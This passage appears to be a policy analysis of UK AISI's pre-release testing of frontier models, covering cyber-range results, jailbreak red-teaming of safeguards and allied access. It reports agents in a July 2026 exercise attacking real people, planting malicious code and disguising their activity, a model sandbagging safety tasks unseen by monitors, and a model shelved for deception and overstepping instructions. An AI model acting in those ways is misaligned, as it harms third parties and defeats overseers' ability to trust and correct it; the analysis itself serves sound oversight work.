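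Zero Energy is also the clearest recent example of AISI using early access. Staff tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within about a week, leaving the company a few days at most to respond to the results. The public learned GPT-6 Astra's results almost three months after its release.

### How the budget changes the score

Agents usually do better with more computing power, so a score means little unless the computing budget is also known. Testers measure this budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the April tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

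To track progress over time, AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. AISI deliberately keeps the token budget for these estimates low, at 2.5 million per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 per year (2^(12/8)). By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

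By then the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to challenge the newest models. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low budget. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the others would take. It was confident about the direction of the trend but uncertain about the exact pace.

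The cap makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap. If AISI had stopped each run at 2.5 million, it might have reported, reassuringly, that the model failed. A fixed budget is fine for a government that wants to compare this year's model with last year's. But a test of what a determined attacker could do should have a budget as large as the attacker's, and almost anyone can afford $168.

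The software writer Drew Breunig, cited by Willison, concluded from the Mythos results that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. The same applies to testers, although time may limit them more than money. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, but each takes 15 hours, so testers would need to run them in parallel to fit them into a short testing window.

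The software around a model also affects its score. In one experiment for the Trends Report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving a model's tools and instructions for hacking tasks, and its score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens as with a basic setup to reach a 25% success rate. AISI had less than two weeks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, so a low score from a rushed test may partly reflect basic tools.

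### Cheating and holding back

Cheating in a hacking test means getting the answer without using the skill being tested. For example, a model might find the hidden text in a file that the testers forgot to remove. AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so its success rates are only as reliable as its checks of what the models did. It has built software to help staff follow an agent's work and spot cheating.

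Cheating is harder to define in Zero Energy because the designers had planned no route, so any route that worked could count as a solution. They did not intend the models to use the faulty router, but a real attack that exploited such a fault would still be a successful intrusion. AISI disclosed the fault as a limitation of the test, so readers can decide how much to discount the result.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, is the opposite of cheating. It may lead a government to believe that a dangerous model is harmless, whereas cheating causes a false alarm at worst. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for written statements of intent to underperform and found none. In a few cases, a model detected the test and behaved differently. AISI acknowledged that its method could miss sandbagging that did not appear in a model's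 written reasoning.

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). These were OpenAI's internal tasks, so the finding does not show that Astra held back in AISI's tests. It can hardly have held back much on Zero Energy, since it succeeded every time. But a low score from Astra on another test would now be much harder to trust.

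Models may also identify who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated part of its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

### Kimi K3 and testing after release

In a preliminary report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. This fitted AISI's earlier finding that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

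The Kimi K3 study is a useful comparison because testers get almost complete access to an open-weight model when it is released. They can train it further, remove its refusals and study its internal activity, without asking the developer or working to a deadline. AISI has asked American companies for less access than this. Early access to an open-weight model would therefore only let testers start sooner.

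That time could still be valuable, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, and safeguards are then a weaker defence. Monitoring, filters and limits on users all depend on controlling access to the model, as The Decoder explains. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, but testers got past its refusals by trying again. However, Western institutes are not known to get Chinese models early, so they have the least notice of the models for which it would help most.

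With a closed model, special permission adds more than early access does. AISI could have bought ordinary access to GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day, but the model's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the Zero Energy attack. The institute needed OpenAI to switch them off, which OpenAI could also have done after the launch. Most of what the public learned from Zero Energy depended on that permission. Early access mattered to OpenAI and to the officials who might have to prepare for the model.

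Testing closed models can also give warning about open ones. If open models are four to seven months behind, one with the abilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026 would be freely available between about August and November. AISI considers the gap a chance for defenders to prepare, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Starting tests three weeks before release would lengthen a four-month warning by less than a fifth. For this purpose, publishing results promptly and testing with safeguards switched off matter more than starting a few weeks early.

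### The accident in AISI's laboratory

AISI's *Incident Report* describes one hacking exercise in July 2026, in which staff ran seven models 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an old one. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5. That is 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and 21% of Mythos 5's 43. These figures aren't general rates of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages, accounts and files in public places, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort.

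In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. When someone challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several attempts narrowly failed and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

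The agents were trying to finish the task staff had set them. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to finish within its limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to stay away from real people. AISI could not say whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

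The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring. Until then, nobody had been watching the agents live.

AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and admitted it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In future, staff would have to justify internet access each time, and new controls would limit what agents could reach. AISI also promised live monitoring that could block an agent, checks that each task was solvable by the intended route, and a search of past tests for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October, AISI described the security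 changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later, it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

AISI also based a test on the accident. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That finding would have been hard to publish if AISI had hidden the accident.

The agents used an internet connection that staff had left open. They did not break out of the isolated machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and AISI described no theft or leak of a model. For a developer deciding whether to trust AISI with an unreleased model, the accident is therefore weak evidence that AISI would lose the company's secrets, but strong evidence that AISI's precautions had fallen behind the models. The risk may also be greater with an unreleased model, because nobody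 has much experience of how it behaves and because testers learn most about its abilities when its safeguards are off.

OpenAI was willing to continue. It gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, weeks after the accident, and in November supplied GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's position is less clear. It withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, possibly for reasons unrelated to the accident, and the Zero Energy report covers no Anthropic models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

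## Whether the tests changed models or releases

A test can be accurate and still have no practical effect. Advance access might have four such effects: a developer fixes a flaw, a safeguard becomes harder to break, a developer delays or restricts a release, or a government prepares for what a model can do. There is good evidence that developers fixed flaws, but little evidence that AISI's findings changed a release.

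| Possible effect | Best evidence | Who vouches for it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw fixed | AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports in 2025, and OpenAI describes several kinds of repair | The developer in detail, AISI in general terms | Good |
| A safeguard strengthened | By the end of that work, new jailbreaks took more skill and set off more alarms | The developer, reporting AISI's view | Fair |
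| A release delayed or restricted | The best-known cases of 2026 trace back to companies or to Washington | Nobody credits AISI | Very weak |
| A government better prepared | AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on cyber defence, and its warnings reached the prime minister | The government, without naming a test that prompted action | Weak |

### Flaws that developers fixed

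The best evidence comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The attacks continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

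AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and further trained the classifiers that check prompts and replies for dangerous content. One set of flaws, in the product's configuration, let harmful material through without triggering any check. Testing the model alone would have missed these flaws, so AISI's work partly answers the objection that laboratory tests ignore the product around a model. OpenAI did not say how many flaws it fixed, how severe they were, or which it fixed before launch.

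Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions of it, including before the releases of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured the system instead of patching that flaw alone. Anthropic also patched a way of misleading the classifiers and improved its detection of disguised requests. It was still working on its response to the most recent jailbreak, which the testers produced with an automated attack system.

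Anthropic credits these discoveries to "government red-teamers" without separating the British from the Americans. If CAISI found the jailbreak that led to the redesign, the episode is good evidence for government testing but little evidence of the value of giving an ally access. Anthropic also says testers found flaws before and after deployment, but does not date each one.

The timing is clearer for two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

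Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, but they attacked the released version. The fix whose timing is clearest therefore came after the public was already using the flawed system. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", which is an argument for close and lasting access, not only a few weeks before launch.

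The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. It neither listed the flaws nor confirmed particular fixes, so outsiders must rely on the companies for those details. Still, AISI publicly welcomed the companies' accounts, and a company that invented fixes would have risked being contradicted by two governments that knew the facts.

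A reported fix also isn't always a confirmed one, as with the change to GPT-5.5's safeguards that AISI could not check.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's larger total, dozens of vulnerabilities, comes from the annual report of AISI's department. It counts vulnerabilities found, which may range from trivial to very serious, not those fixed. In its review of the year's performance, DSIT (2026) emphasises other achievements: more than 30 models tested, over 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major developers. AISI's work falls under an objective called "technology you can trust". The department's only indicator for that objective is the share of adults who have encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which a fix to a biological safeguard would not affect.

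### Stronger safeguards

A patch may stop one attack but leave a similar one working, so a more useful measure of a safeguard's strength is how hard the next attack is to find. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, OpenAI's full moderation system was "substantially strengthened" during their work together. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

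AISI could keep testing because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a real attacker to reach. Fixing them was still worthwhile, since attackers may find the same failures more slowly. But a dozen reports from testers with these advantages do not mean that a dozen attacks were imminent.

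AISI's Trends Report also showed improvement, as its experts took far longer to break some newer biological safeguards. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) stressed that AISI could still bypass every system.

It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to AISI, because OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and the company worked with several other outside groups. AISI may have found flaws that everyone else missed, or it may have been one of many good teams.

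Some evidence suggests that fixes now last longer. In 2024, a jailbreak that AISI had designed for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on the next. By September 2026, OpenAI was retrying jailbreaks from earlier testing on GPT-6 Astra to make sure they no longer worked. OpenAI had tested its monitors on a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks in 2025, but it does not say whether it still uses them. If it does, AISI's attacks are helping to protect models that its staff may never have tested.

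In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training methods. Its system card mentions internal and external jailbreak testing, but that general reference to external testing isn't enough evidence to credit AISI with the improvement.

### Releases that somebody delayed or restricted

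The joint tests of 2024 are an early example of a bad result that did not stop a launch. The safeguards on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly, and Anthropic released the model after receiving the institutes' initial findings. The release may have been reasonable, since the model's abilities were modest by later standards and rival models had similar weaknesses.

Several developers restricted or withdrew models in 2026 for reasons other than the institutes' tests. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public that spring because of its own safety concerns. AISI had early access to the model and may have made Anthropic more determined to withhold it, but AISI's findings came out only after the announcement.

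In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The administration cited security concerns and was still building its system for testing models, so the restriction was a precaution and is a poor example of a test changing a release. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

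The most drastic intervention was the American export controls of 12 June. The Next Web reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to the controls. According to Fortune (2026), the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned.

AISI had reported flaws in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, but those reports had no comparable effect. The difference probably had more to do with who received the finding than with its quality. Jassy took his to a government that could act against an American company, whereas AISI usually reports to the developer and to a government that cannot take such action.

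### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, shows that a company can stop a model on its own. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without asking for further directions.

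Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, attributes the cancellation to internal testing. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so its tendency to exceed its instructions was a fault in the ability OpenAI was trying to sell. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra and two smaller new models on the market, so it gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have if that had been its only new product. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

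The cancellation weakens the claim that companies never act on their own bad results. It also makes it harder to credit AISI with influence over releases, because it became public while the White House was asking developers to keep new models from the institute. AISI may have seen an early copy before then, but neither Ray nor Gangwar describes the institute playing any role.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) happened to publish its study of unsanctioned attacks by the older GPT-6 Astra on the same day. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models.

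Both findings can be true, because OpenAI measured behaviour over a wide range of ordinary work, while AISI concentrated on one dangerous situation in which its own agents had misbehaved before. AISI's study gave the public a reason to qualify OpenAI's reassurance. But it came out 25 days after the launch, so it could not have informed the release decision unless AISI had privately shared an early version with OpenAI.

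### What the "Critical" rating shows

AISI supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for Astra, but its support had no visible effect on the decision. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating because preliminary test results were so strong. It confirmed the rating at the start of September, three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

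OpenAI responded to the rating with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, stricter isolation during development and closer monitoring. But OpenAI itself had assigned the rating, and AISI's known contribution before the launch was about monitoring the model, not its hacking ability.

The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly more likely to have influenced OpenAI, because AISI ran the model on Zero Energy a few days before its launch. The result could have reassured OpenAI that it was right to keep the stricter precautions. It would have had more effect if OpenAI had been planning to give the model a lower rating, but nothing suggests that it was.

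The AISI results also support only part of the definition. A model can reach OpenAI's threshold by exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy resembles the second kind of attack, but it uses one simulated network with no active defenders, so its results cannot show that a model could succeed against many real networks.

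Corroboration is still useful here because a company may have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to play it down. A "Critical" rating warns the public, but it also advertises a very capable model. AISI's tests make the rating harder to dismiss as marketing. The same cyber range could also show that a developer had rated a similar model too low, which would give the institute a real chance to change a decision.

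### Were governments better prepared?

Ministers and officials may have acted on AISI's results even when developers did not, though much of that action would be invisible to the public. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with AI companies and within government.

The clearest public link is to the NCSC, the government's authority on cyber defence. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. The work appeared on AISI's blog shortly before the report on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, so the published results cannot have prompted it. AISI staff had the model before it was announced, so their private knowledge of it might have prompted the work, but the two bodies could equally have been responding to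 the general trend.

AISI also used the model abilities it measures, on a small scale, to improve its own defences. In July its engineers published a case study in which they had frontier models search the institute's research platform for configuration mistakes. This did not need advance access, because models already on the market could do the work.

The larger British measures seem less connected to pre-release testing. DSIT introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 and launched the £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026, both before the striking cyber results of that spring. The department's top official mentioned "early signs of AI itself reshaping the threat landscape" and wrote that DSIT had worked with the NCSC, regulators and industry to respond, but he did not connect the response to anything AISI had found in an unreleased model.

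DSIT's list of its main risks also does not help AISI's case. One risk is that the department fails to spot strategically important technologies. The listed precautions include scanning for new developments and a system for sharing warning signs across government, but they do not name AISI, although the institute's founding mission was to minimise surprise. The omission may be an accident of drafting. In any case, the report covers the year to 31 March 2026, so it could not show what the department did about Mythos.

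Steps that came after the spring results include the October plan to make infrastructure operators report AI-related breaches and Burnham's November call for international rules. AISI clearly influenced Burnham, who read from its letter in Parliament. But nobody has publicly shown a case of what advance access is supposed to make possible, where testers find a new ability before launch, officials warn a hospital or power company, and the organisation fixes a vulnerability before the model is released.

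The timing of AISI's results makes it possible that they also influenced policy in Washington. By early May 2026 the White House was preparing to control access to the most powerful models, and Axios linked the change to Mythos and to GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos's abilities. Five days earlier, AISI had published figures showing much the same thing. However, American officials also had their own testers and Anthropic's public warnings.

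### Why proof is hard to find

The statements praising the work of 2025 all rely on what two developers chose to disclose, so the evidence is narrower than the number of statements suggests. AISI referred its readers to the two company posts, and NIST (2025) did the same two weeks later when it reported "concrete security improvements". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats that the institutes' testing improved its systems. Each developer had an interest in appearing both open and secure. The institutes had an interest in showing results, because governments are more likely to fund a testing body that gets them.

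Fixes are also hard to verify from outside, because once a developer has fixed a flaw, an outsider who tries the attack sees it fail and cannot tell whether it ever worked. With ordinary software, researchers often publish a flaw after the repair, and anyone can compare the old version with the new. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the old safeguards without leaving a copy for others to examine. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the NCSC published work on adapting cybersecurity disclosure practices to AI safeguards. A dated public notice some months after each fix, with the dangerous details left out, would show who found the flaw and whether they found it before release.

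The harder problem is that nobody knows what the developer would have released without the test. The developer's own staff might have found the same flaw a week later. A company might take more care because it knows that AISI will test its model, so AISI could improve a model even if its tests find nothing wrong. Or the company might take less care because it expects outsiders to catch its mistakes.

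Developers could make the first of these questions easier to answer by publishing how much their lists of flaws overlap with AISI's. Suppose a company has found 30 flaws and AISI reports 12, including 9 the company already knew, so AISI has added 3. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. The company already knew three-quarters of the flaws AISI reported, so its 30 are probably about three-quarters of the total, which would be 40 (30 × 12 / 9). The two teams together have found 33, so about 7 remain undiscovered.

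The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is quite true. Both teams find the easy flaws, which makes the estimated total too low. Anthropic gave government testers its documented vulnerabilities so that they would not search blindly. If testers avoid known flaws, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Even so, a count of new discoveries would be more informative than the total number of reports.

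The September 2026 interruption allows another, rougher comparison. After years of usually giving AISI early access to its main models, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without the institute's tests. If outsiders later found many more serious flaws in those two models than in the ones before and after them, that would suggest AISI's work had made a difference. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because other testers examined Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's own methods were changing.

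## What allies other than Britain receive

Other allied governments have signed agreements on AI testing, and a few have received powerful models to help defend their computer networks. But no public record shows any of them testing American frontier models before release, as Britain's AISI does.

Other kinds of cooperation can be mistaken for advance access. An agreement between institutes may cover only information, test methods and staff exchanges. A government that gets a model for cyber defence uses it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, whereas evaluators study the model itself. RUSI also distinguishes governments that assess models from defenders who use them.

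The distinction is harder to draw for Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company has never offered to the public. Everyone who uses Mythos technically has it before public release, but a ministry or bank that gets the model two months after the first American companies, to check its own software, is more like a late customer than an early tester.

| Ally | Known cooperation | Restricted model for cyber defence | Advance access for evaluation |
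|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Memorandum with Anthropic, 2025; partnership with Britain, June 2026 | Mythos, by 2 June 2026, for the government and some banks | Not established |
| South Korea | Member of the International Network | Not established | Not established |
| Singapore | Member of the International Network; helped lead its exercises | Not established | Not established |
| Canada | Statement with Britain, 2024 | Not established | Not established |
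| Australia | Statement with Anthropic, April 2026; memorandum with Britain, May 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| France | Research collaboration with Britain, 2024; statement with Germany, July 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Germany | Statements with Britain, June 2026, and France, July 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| European Union | The AI Office is a member of the International Network | Mythos 5 and OpenAI models, for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not established; OpenAI offered the AI Office GPT-5.5 after its release |

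A government marked "not established" may still receive some access. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, and some of these governments may have been among the recipients. None of the eight is known to have published a result from testing a frontier model before its release.

### How Japan got Mythos

By early May 2026, Japan was negotiating with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026). The Japanese government had also ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy because of the model.

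On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). About three weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it had added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so with access, and Katayama confirmed that her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)).

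Bessent's role suggests that the US government was already involved in deciding which allies could use Mythos, or at least knew Anthropic's plans. The executive order that gave it a formal preview of new models came only on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the expansion.

Japan received access to Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) describes a government hurrying to protect its systems with the same kind of AI that might be used to attack them. Katayama's statement leaves open whether the Japan AI Safety Institute could use the model too. The institute has its own memorandum with Anthropic, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on a visit to Tokyo. In *Opening our Tokyo office*, Anthropic presents the memorandum as a step towards shared evaluation standards, which falls well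 short of promising access to its next model.

The US export directive came ten days after Japan's access became public, but it named Mythos 5, not the earlier version Japan had received. The first exemptions, in late June, went to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It is unclear whether Japan later received Mythos 5. In June the Japanese government published a draft revision of its national AI plan that called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*).

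### Europe's longer wait

European officials received an offer from OpenAI before they received one from Anthropic. On 11 May OpenAI said it planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and a cyber version of it (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (2026)). Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, welcomed the offer and said access would help the Commission monitor the model's deployment. He could not yet say whether the model would go to the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, or the Commission's digital department (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026)). GPT-5.5 was already on the market, so this was not advance access.

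Anthropic was slower to agree. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to demand that ENISA get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model in Parliament, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier then warned that the Commission would ensure it got any access it needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that, despite its laws, the EU still depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

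By the end of May, Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving Mythos to important organisations (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)), but the agency had to wait for access. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). By then, selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

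OpenAI had released Astra only a week before Regnier's announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasted this with Anthropic's delay to argue that access depends heavily on the company. It also noted that the Commission has not said whether political pressure produced the Anthropic agreement. The new legal powers may have helped, but Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before they took effect. The American export controls may explain some of the delay.

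It is also unclear what ENISA was doing with the model. Regnier called it testing, and Bloomberg described Glasswing as a way for organisations to test Mythos before a wider release, but RUSI counts Glasswing as access for defenders to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which safeguards were switched on, so even a published score would be hard to compare with AISI's.

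Some national agencies in Europe may also have access to restricted models. OpenAI reports in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies since early May 2026 to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. Those agencies could include French or German ones. This access is also for defence.

### What the institutes have promised one another

AISI's early results on Mythos Preview made other countries want to work with it. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

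The first new agreement was with Australia. Narayan and his Australian counterpart, Andrew Charlton, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May. The two institutes are to share information and carry out joint research, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible. Neither government's summary mentions sharing models. The Australian Government noted that its institute was still being set up.

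The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, dated 30 June, is looser. It commits the two countries to sharing best practice on evaluation, aligning their research priorities and exchanging expertise. It does not commit them to sharing models or results from particular tests. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, added that the cooperation respects the AI Office's powers under EU law.

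Germany would have had little use for an unreleased model that day, because its National Security Council had decided to create an institute only on 8 June. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes a small "nucleus" that draws on staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network agency. The nucleus was reportedly at work by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

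The German institute is not supposed to regulate anyone. Interest groups argued that developers would cooperate more readily with a body clearly separate from the regulators, and Britain makes the same argument for voluntary testing. But the institute is starting inside two regulators, so developers may wonder how widely their confidential information will be shared. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks the government has yet to answer a more important question, which is what should happen when the institute's researchers find a serious risk.

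Britain has similar arrangements with other countries. Under the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, signed on 14 June, the British and Japanese institutes are to work together on the science of evaluation, though the partnership creates no legal obligations. Britain and Canada announced cooperation between their institutes in 2024 (Canadian and UK governments' *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*). AISI began a research collaboration with Inria, a French public research institute, in February 2024. France and Germany issued a joint statement in July 2026, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

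Under these agreements, allies mostly receive know-how, which is useful because an institute with no tests and few staff would waste a two-week testing window. But the agreements are not evidence that advance access has spread beyond Britain.

### The International Network and its exercises

Most of the allies also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation.

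Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare their methods. In the pilot, in November 2024, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already made public. They used two software platforms, Moonshot and AISI's Inspect, and documented their settings to see how differences in method affected the results. The Network published lessons about how to run such tests rather than about Llama itself.

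The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Its aim was again to improve testing methods, according to the Network's report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer it in another language, which gives allies a practical reason to run some tests themselves.

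In the third exercise, published in July 2025, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led again, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so it had some technical ability a year before its enforcement powers began.

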